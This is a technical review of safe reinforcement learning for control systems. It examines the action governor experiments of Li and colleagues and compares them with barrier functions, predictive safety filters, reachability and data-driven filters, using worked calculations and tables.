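In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues gave the unsupervised learner a fairer chance. The system was the tool carriage on a spring, with an unknown mass between 0.5 and 1.5 kg. It had to travel back and forth between the spring's neutral point and a work station 5 m away without hitting the station hard. Its speed limit was 5 m/s for most of the way. From 3.3 m onwards, the limit at position $x$ was

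$$|v| \le 0.5 + 2.95\,(5-x)$$

which leaves 0.5 m/s at the moment of contact. (The printed value of the slope is −2.95, but a minus sign would make the limit negative and contradict the description in the text.)

The electromagnet can pull the carriage towards the station but cannot push it away, so the supervisor can slow the carriage on the approach only by reducing the force and letting the spring and damping brake it. A hand calculation from the paper's equations shows that the supervisor must do this well before the carriage reaches the speed limit.

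At 4 m the speed limit is 3.45 m/s. A carriage travelling at that speed would have to slow down at 10.2 m/s² to stay below the falling limit. With the magnet off, the spring pulls back with 3.55 N and the damping with 2.76 N, while the disturbance can push forwards with 1 N. The remaining 5.31 N slows the heaviest carriage at only 3.5 m/s². If the disturbance keeps pushing, the carriage will break the limit even though its speed is allowed at 4 m. To be sure of landing at 0.5 m/s, it must pass the 4 m mark at no more than about 2.4 m/s.

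Before any further learning, Li and colleagues tested the supervisor with an already trained policy. In one run, the disturbance always pushed in the direction of travel as hard as the bounds allowed. The policy broke the limits on its own but stayed within them when supervised. The supervised policy also stayed within the limits in 500 further simulations with random masses and disturbances. The single run tested the allowance for disturbances more severely, because random pushes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Even 500 random runs may never include the long push in one direction that the supervisor has to withstand.

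For the learning experiment, the researchers changed the carriage's mass to 1.3 kg and moved the station to 5.5 m. The existing policy had to adapt to both changes while the carriage kept working. This is closer to the method's purpose than the cruise control test, because a machine in use has to adapt without breaking anything. The reward included a penalty equal to the square of the speed above the limit, which discouraged violations even without the supervisor.

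Over 20 runs, the violation rate of the learner without the supervisor fell steadily during training, but its trained policy still broke the limits occasionally. The learner with the supervisor had no violations, and both policies moved the carriage to its targets satisfactorily. This is stronger evidence for the supervisor than the car experiment, because a penalty for speeding reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

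The supervisor's existing guarantee covers the change in mass, because 1.3 kg is within the range it already allowed for. The station's position is part of the speed limit, which the supervisor treats as known, so it needs the new position to guarantee a soft landing at 5.5 m. The experiment therefore shows that the policy can adapt to an unknown mass, but not that the supervisor can guarantee a soft landing when the station's position is unknown.

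It also barely tests non-convex limits, which are one of the main reasons the action governor's calculations are more complicated. With these numbers, the allowed region would be convex except for a small notch. The speed limit jumps from 5 to about 5.5 m/s at 3.3 m and falls back to 5 m/s before 3.5 m. In 2020, Li and colleagues simulated a robot driving around a diamond, but that robot had a fixed controller and did not learn.

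### How fast and how safe is the imitation network?

Li and colleagues used the same carriage to test the neural network that imitates the policy and supervisor together. In the run they show, the network moved the carriage to its targets and landed it softly. The network took over 95% less computing time than the policy with its supervisor, averaged over 500 runs with random starting states and disturbances.

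However, Li and colleagues do not report how often violations occurred in these runs. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, an engineer would need to know the frequency and size of the violations as well as the timing result. For a soft landing, a contact speed of 0.55 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s would probably be harmless, but 2 m/s might not be.

### Learning a model instead of a policy

The learner can also improve by learning how the system moves. Nan Li and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper on the generalized action governor, using a system with two state variables:

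$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + u + \sin(10\,x_1)$$

The first variable behaves like a position and the second like a velocity. The position had to stay between −20 and 20, the velocity between −4 and 10, and the action between −6 and 6. The supervisor had no model of the sine term and treated it as a disturbance between −1 and 1, the full range of the sine.

Because the original controller ignored the sine term, the state never settled at its target of zero. The term changes sign whenever the position moves by about 0.31, so near the target it kept pushing the state back and forth.

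Li and colleagues used a *Koopman* model to correct this. The idea is to describe a nonlinear system by a linear rule with more variables. An engineer chooses several functions of the state, which control engineers call *observables*, and collects them in a list $z$. An algorithm then looks for matrices that predict the next list from the current one:

$$z' \approx Az + Bu$$

Once the matrices are known, standard methods for linear systems can choose the actions. After each step, the algorithm compared the predicted $z'$ with the actual $z'$ and adjusted the matrices to reduce the error. A new linear quadratic regulator, computed from the updated matrices, proposed the next action, and the supervisor corrected it if necessary.

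The supervisor used its own equations and a disturbance bound of ±1, never the learned model, so a bad estimate could worsen the controller's performance but not make it unsafe. Li and colleagues consider this a good division of work because engineers often know how large a disturbance can be long before they know how it behaves.

During learning, the system restarted every 20 steps from a random state in the safe set. No violations occurred, and the average cost, based on $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 10u^2$, fell and then levelled off. After learning, the learned controller kept the state much closer to zero than the original controller did.

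However, the choice of observables made the task easy. Li and colleagues used these four:

$$z = \big(x_1,\; x_2,\; \sin(10x_1),\; \sin(10x_1 + 10x_2)\big)$$

The third is the term the original controller left out. The fourth is the value the third will have at the next step, because the next position is $x_1 + x_2$. With this list, every entry except the fourth has an exact linear rule. The starting model already had the correct rules for the position and for the known part of the velocity, so the algorithm only had to find two missing coefficients for the first three entries, both equal to 1.

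An engineer who did not know the form of the disturbance could not have chosen the observables so well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the observables can significantly affect performance and that how to choose them is an open problem. Their result shows that the supervisor can protect this kind of learning, but it does not show how much the learning would help on a system whose equations are unknown.

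The falling cost is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the published curve is the running average since the start of learning. After enough random restarts, such an average levels off even if the controller never changes, and it can fall before then if the first few states happen to be high-cost. There is no curve for the original controller with the same restarts. The smaller oscillation around zero is better evidence because it comes from a direct comparison of the two controllers.

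The printed starting state in that comparison, a position of 14 and a velocity of 6, does not fit the printed limits. After one step the position is 20, exactly at the limit. Even with the strongest allowed action of −6, the velocity is then $6 - 6 + \sin(140) \approx 0.98$, so the position after two steps is 20.98. No supervisor could have kept this trajectory within the limits, although Li and colleagues report that theirs did. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the starting state or in one of the limits. Such a misprint would not affect the oscillation near zero, which depends little on the starting state.

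### Tests on physical machines

All of these experiments were simulations, and Li, Chu and Kalabić left tests on the real suspension rig for future work. A physical machine always has noise and delays, which a simulation includes only if someone adds them. It also has friction and wear, which the supervisor's equations may leave out.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (July 2026), Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues reported training a learner on a physical laboratory rig. The rig is nonlinear and has one degree of freedom, so a single number describes its position. Their supervisor works on the same principle as an action governor, though it is not one. They count a state as unsafe if it breaks a limit or the system has passed a "point of no return", after which no action can prevent a violation. The point of no return is the idea behind the unrecoverable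 set.

Schäfer and colleagues compute the safe options by *model predictive control*, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead. The controller usually makes a new plan at every step, which can take too long for machines that need very frequent commands. Schäfer and colleagues instead plan beforehand, finding all combinations of state and action that allow the system to stay within its limits. They store these as a *feasible state-action space*. During and after training, a filter replaces any action outside this space with one inside it.

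The 2022 action governor stores only the safe states, so it has to predict the next state to check whether an action is safe. A filter that stores safe state-action pairs can look up which actions are allowed in the current state. The stored set is larger, with one more dimension for every actuator. This is manageable for a rig with one degree of freedom, because position, velocity and one action make only three dimensions.

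Schäfer and colleagues report that the learner explored successfully on the rig and that its policy converged stably. This supports the central claim of the action governor papers, that a learner can train on a real machine under a supervisor that uses a precomputed safe set. The result is weaker evidence for larger systems, because the rig has only one degree of freedom and so avoids the growth in computation that makes safe sets hard to calculate.

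Three of the same researchers tried a less strict method in the same month. In *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026) simulated a helicopter with one degree of freedom and strict limits on its pitch. They used knowledge of the physics to add terms to the training that discourage violations, rather than blocking actions. This reduced violations substantially, and the helicopter still followed its target reliably. As with the speeding penalty for the carriage, violations were still possible.

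In the doctoral thesis *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Elnagdi (2026) trained teams of robots in simulation to move in formation. Each robot had a safety filter based on model predictive control, and no collisions occurred during training. The learned controller then worked on larger teams and on physical robots without further training. This shows that a policy trained with a safety filter can transfer from simulation to hardware. Because no learning took place on the hardware, the experiment did not test whether the robots could explore safely there, which is the harder problem and the one the action governor is meant to solve.

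Elnagdi also found that fixed filters often made the robots overcautious and hindered learning, whereas the supervised learner in the cruise control experiment improved faster. The two findings are compatible because the cruise control supervisor kept the car close to its target, which guided the learner toward its goal. A filter that keeps robots far apart would hinder learning when their task requires them to move close together. To address this, Elnagdi added a second learner that adjusts the filter's settings to suit the surroundings.

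The table compares the four simulated experiments with the test on the laboratory rig:

| Experiment | Final test | Violations | Other results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, 2019 | Simulation, supervisor off | 1.9% for the performance-seeking learner, 0% for the cautious one and the combination, 1.8% for the standard controller | Combination's return 2% better than the standard controller's | Returns may be on different scales |
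| Car following, 2021 | Simulation, supervisor on | None in training or validation | About 30 ms per correction and 130 s per training episode | Unsupervised learner started outside the limits and had no penalty for violations |
| Soft landing, 2022 | Simulation, supervisor on | None in 500 random runs or in 20 training runs | Imitation network over 95% faster | No violation rate for the network |
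| Koopman model, 2022 | Simulation, supervisor on | None reported during learning | Smaller oscillation around the target | Observables contained the unknown term |
| Laboratory rig, 2026 | Hardware, filter on | Successful exploration reported | Stable convergence | Only one degree of freedom |

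## How does this method compare with other ways of supervising a learner?

Several other supervisors are available, all designed to keep the system in some version of the safe set. They differ in where that set comes from, how much of the work is done beforehand, and what information about the system they require.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ gives every state a safety margin, which is negative outside the safe set and zero or positive inside it. The supervisor allows only actions that don't shrink the margin too quickly. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use the condition

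$$h(x(t+1)) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x(t)), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

and solve a quadratic programme at each step to find the smallest correction that satisfies it. With $\eta = 1$, the next state only has to be in the safe set, which is the action governor's condition. A smaller $\eta$ makes the supervisor step in earlier.

For the 2020 car, a suitable margin is the clearance beyond 2 m that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. At a gap of 6.5 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, this is 0.5 m. With $\eta = 0.25$, the car may lose at most a quarter of this margin in one step. By a hand calculation, the supervisor then brakes at 1.73 m/s², whereas the action governor brakes at 0.94 m/s².

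The method works only if every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition. The gap minus 2 m, for example, is not a valid barrier function, because it is still positive in states where full braking comes too late. Cheng and colleagues assume that the engineer already has a valid safe set, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to compute. The action governor's recursion computes one, so the two methods can work together.

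Cheng and colleagues use only *affine* barriers, each of which has a single flat boundary. One sloping boundary that covers closing speeds of up to 8 m/s would require a gap of at least 16.5 m at 4 m/s, where 6 m is enough. Seventeen boundaries with $\eta = 1$ would reproduce the car's exact safe set. But any number of flat boundaries combined this way always encloses a convex region, so they can't describe the space around an obstacle.

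Their model can be inaccurate, so the supervisor learns the part of the dynamics that the equations leave out. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a function from data and gives a range of error, and plans for the worst value in that range. Cheng and colleagues state that the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$, provided the quadratic programme never has to relax the condition. If it relaxes the condition by up to $\varepsilon$, the margin can fall to $-\varepsilon/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.25$, a relaxation of 0.1 m could therefore let the margin fall to −0.4 m.

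The proof also doesn't establish a 95% probability of safety for a whole run. A range of two standard deviations covers the true value about 95% of the time at one state, but safety requires it to do so at every state the system visits. If the errors were independent, the range would cover the true value at every step of a 100-step run only 0.6% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are usually related, so the real figure should be higher.

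Cheng and colleagues also use the corrections to guide the learner. They criticise earlier supervisors, including the 2018 scheme of Li, Kalabić and Chu, for not doing this, although that scheme did penalise the learner for each correction. In their method, a neural network learns the past corrections and adds them to later proposals. If the supervisor has changed coasting to braking at 0.94 m/s², the learner's next proposals in that state start from about −0.94 m/s². The quadratic programme still checks the sum, so errors in this network cannot make the action unsafe.

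The method was tested in simulation on a pendulum and on a chain of five cars in which the learner controlled the fourth. The pendulum model's values for mass and length were 40% too high. The supervised learners had no violations. Without the supervisor, almost all the car trials had collisions, even late in training. One supervised learner never found a good way to drive but still avoided collisions, so safety did not depend on successful learning. However, the controlled car had more information than the action governor's car, because it received the position, speed and acceleration of every other car.

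### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* stores only a small safe set, the *terminal set*, and plans a route to it at every step. It solves

$$\min_{v_0,\ldots,v_{N-1}} \|u-v_0\|^2$$

where $u$ is the proposed action and $v_0,\ldots,v_{N-1}$ is a plan that respects all limits and ends in the terminal set. The filter applies $v_0$ and plans again at the next step. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one. Li, Chu and Kalabić's planned corrections for the suspension were a similar idea.

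For the car, the terminal set could contain all states with a gap of at least 2 m in which the car is no longer closing. With the car at 6.5 m, closing at 4 m/s and proposing to coast, the result depends on the length of the plan:

| Steps in the plan | 7 | 8 | 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied acceleration | no plan exists | −2 m/s² | −0.94 m/s² |

Planning nine steps ahead gives the same answer as the action governor without storing a description of the full safe set, but it requires more computation while the car is moving. An obstacle makes this computation harder because the plan then needs yes/no variables at every future step.

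When there are disturbances, the filter can plan a *tube*, a range of states around the intended path that contains everywhere the system might go. A feedback rule pulls the system back towards the path so that the tube doesn't grow too wide.

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces the written model with five small neural networks. Each network predicts its own tube, and the filter allows an action only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. A simple safe controller first collects 8,000 samples, which takes less than three minutes at 50 samples per second. The terminal set grows as the learner explores.

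The safety argument holds only if the networks' predictions cover the real system's path and the terminal set lies inside the true safe set. The second condition is doubtful in practice because Gronauer and colleagues estimate the safe set as the convex hull of all past states for which the filter found a plan, which they describe as an outer approximation. If a robot has been safely on both sides of an obstacle, the hull can include the obstacle. Using an older, smaller estimate reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the support for safety is empirical.

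In four simulated tasks with between two and twelve state variables, the filter had significantly fewer violations than the learners it was compared with. Adding rough equations, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by about another factor of ten. They fell to zero for a pendulum and almost to zero for a drone. In most cases, the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but for a two-joint arm the failure rate reached about 39%. Computation grows with the cube of the planning horizon, so doubling the horizon requires about eight times as much. Gronauer and colleagues leave achieving the speed a real robot needs to future work.

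### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the worst-case safety margin $V$ introduced in the discussion of disturbances. In continuous time, $V$ is the solution of a differential equation, usually computed on a grid of states. The supervisor lets the learner act freely while $V$ is well above zero and takes over when $V$ is close to zero.

This uses the same backward reasoning as the action governor's recursion, but it stores a number at each grid point instead of a list of polytopes. It can handle nonlinear dynamics and forbidden regions of any shape, but the grid becomes too large when there are many state variables. The finite version of Fang and colleagues' generalized action governor has the same limitation.

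*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes how Fisac and colleagues combined reachability with a Gaussian process. New data reduce the model's uncertainty, so the supervisor becomes less cautious over time. The resulting safety guarantee is probabilistic, whereas reachability with a fixed model and firm error bounds can give one that holds with certainty, apart from errors caused by the grid.

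### Filters that need no equations

The *implicit safe set algorithm* needs a simulator but not the equations inside it. Engineers choose a *safety index*, a formula that scores how dangerous a state is. For a car, the score could rise as the gap narrows or the closing speed grows. The supervisor tries actions in the simulator until it finds one that keeps the score low enough.

Whenever the system gets close to danger, some action must be able to lower the index, so the engineer faces the same difficulty as with a barrier function. Even with a valid index, the guarantee covers the real machine only if the simulator predicts the machine's behavior accurately. Yang and colleagues add that hand-designed constraints of this kind, including barrier functions, are usually too restrictive.

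A *Q-learning safety filter* needs no simulator at run time. It learns a second set of Q-values, which estimate the risk of a violation instead of the reward, and blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. It needs examples of violations to learn these values. Gronauer and colleagues tested one such method, SQRL, and deliberately included violations in its initial training data. In most cases, SQRL then had fewer violations than the other learners, though more than the ensemble filter. The evidence for its safety is therefore empirical. If the examples come from the real machine, the machine must have collisions before the filter can learn to prevent them.

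### Expanding the safe set through exploration

Yang and colleagues start with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. From this they compute a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs from which the system can stay within its limits whatever the true model is. The learner explores inside the zone and records what happens. The new data rule out some of the possible next states outside the zone, so the zone can grow. The process repeats until neither the zone nor the model changes.

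Data from inside the zone can provide information about the outside only if the system behaves similarly in similar situations. Yang and colleagues express this with a *Lipschitz constant* $L$. Two next states can be at most $L$ times as far apart as the state-action pairs that led to them. Suppose $L = 2$ and one pair leads to a state of 1. A pair at a distance of 0.5 from it must then lead to a state between 0 and 2. If the rough model allowed anything from −1 to 4, this bound rules out more than half of that range.

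The guarantee holds with certainty if the rough model includes the true behaviour and $L$ is not too small. It also requires a deterministic system, because the method assumes that a pair tried once will always lead to the same state. A lead car that may or may not brake breaks this assumption, unless its behaviour is part of the state.

Overestimating $L$ is safe but can stop exploration almost at once. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, using a grid of 6,355 state-action pairs:

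| Assumed $L$ | 1.73 (true value) | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest possible zone found | 100% | 100% | 1.08% | 0.84% |

An estimate only 16% too high left the learner with about a hundredth of the zone. The researchers recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value, but an engineer who doesn't know the true value can't be sure when to stop.

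The results also depend on the initial model. On a pendulum, the method found about 52% of the largest zone, but only 10% when the initial uncertainty was a third larger. The experiments had no violations, but the systems had only two or three state variables. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is so hard that Yang and colleagues use an approximation.

### Learning the dynamics from recorded data

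In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) keep the barrier-function supervisor but learn its model before the learner starts. They train several neural networks on a million recorded transitions. These can represent complicated dynamics, as long as the action enters the prediction linearly. The supervisor averages the networks' predictions, adds an allowance for error and solves a quadratic programme much like that of Cheng and colleagues.

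In tests on three simulated running robots with speed limits, this method had fewer violations than three learners that limit the expected amount of violation, even though those limits were set to zero. It still had some violations, and the tests did not include another safety filter.

The printed formulas don't support Narava and colleagues' description of their safety constraints as provable. The supervisor's error allowance is the average of the networks' estimates of their own errors. If one network predicts a speed of 1 m/s and another 3 m/s, each with an error of 0.1, the supervisor uses 2 m/s with an error of 0.1, which doesn't account for the difference between the two predictions. The ensemble filter of Gronauer and colleagues avoids this by requiring the action to be safe under every network.

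The formula also subtracts the allowance from the predicted state, which is cautious for a minimum gap but incautious for a speed limit. With a limit of 2 m/s, a predicted speed of 1.9 m/s and an allowance of 0.3 m/s, the supervisor should prepare for 2.2 m/s, but the formula gives 1.6 m/s. The software may handle this differently. The penalty for relaxing the safety condition also lacks the linear term that the extension governor uses to rule out tiny violations. The evidence for this method is therefore empirical.

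### The methods side by side

"Certain" in the table means certain if the method's assumptions hold.

| Method | Model required | Work in advance | Work at each step | Forbidden regions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action governor (Li and colleagues) | Linear or piecewise linear equations with bounded errors | Backward recursion with polytopes | Mixed-integer quadratic programme | Obstacles and other flat-sided regions | Certain |
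| Barrier functions (Cheng and colleagues) | Rough equations, improved with data | Finding a valid barrier | Quadratic programme | Everything outside a convex, flat-sided region | Probable, if the condition is never relaxed |
| Predictive filter with known equations | Equations with bounded errors | Computing a small terminal set | Planning $N$ actions | Obstacles possible, but they make planning harder | Certain |
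| Ensemble predictive filter (Gronauer and colleagues) | Data from a safe controller; rough equations help | Training networks | Planning $N$ actions under every network | Everything outside a convex, flat-sided region | Empirical |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Nonlinear equations with bounded errors | Solving an equation on a grid | Looking up a value | Any shape | Certain apart from grid errors; probable with a Gaussian process |
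| Implicit safe set algorithm | Simulator | Finding a valid safety index | Testing actions in the simulator | Any shape the index can describe | Certain if the simulator is accurate |
| Q-learning safety filter | None | Training on examples of violations | Comparing risk estimates | Any shape | Empirical |
| Expanding feasible zone (Yang and colleagues) | Rough model and a Lipschitz constant | Grid calculation, repeated as data arrive | Looking up allowed actions | Any shape on the grid | Certain for deterministic systems |
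| CAPSULE (Narava and colleagues) | A million recorded transitions | Training networks and choosing a barrier | Quadratic programme | Depends on the barrier | Empirical |

### Do the action governor's claimed advantages hold?

Some barrier-function methods work in discrete time, as the action governor does. Li and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that the action governor, unlike barrier-function methods, uses discrete time from the start and so needs no changes to run on a digital computer. But one of the two barrier-function papers they cite, by Cheng and colleagues, already uses a discrete-time barrier condition. The newer filters of Gronauer, Yang and Narava and their colleagues also work in discrete time.

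Curved barriers are harder to handle in discrete time. In continuous time, the barrier condition is linear in the action whenever the action enters the dynamics linearly, so a quadratic programme is enough for a barrier of any smooth shape. In discrete time, this is generally true only for flat barriers. A round obstacle, for example, makes the set of allowed actions non-convex, a difficulty that the action governor handles with yes/no variables.

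The claim about non-convex regions is stronger but has limits. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already handled such regions with barrier functions and reference governors. They claim an advantage only for piecewise affine systems, and say they knew of no barrier-function method that handled both unknown parameters and disturbances in such systems. The versions by Cheng and colleagues and by Gronauer and colleagues need convex regions, so the action governor has an advantage over them near obstacles. It has no such advantage over reachability or the expanding feasible zone, which allow any shape but need a grid. Unlike any of these other methods, the action governor can compute the largest safe set without a grid for linear systems with obstacles.

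The action governor needs no redesign when the learner changes, but other safety filters share this advantage. Li and colleagues claimed it in 2020 when comparing the action governor with reference governors, which typically assume a fixed, linear controller. Cheng and colleagues ran their supervisor with two different learning algorithms, and Gronauer and colleagues say that theirs can work with any. The 2022 action governor paper notes that robust model predictive control typically requires engineers to redesign the controller. A predictive safety filter avoids this because it uses the same kind of planning only to correct the learner's proposed actions.

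The learned filters still depend on the learner in a way that the action governor does not. The ensemble filter's terminal set, for example, grows only where the previous learner has been. A new learner with a different task may need states that the old one never visited, and would have to wait for the set to expand to include them.
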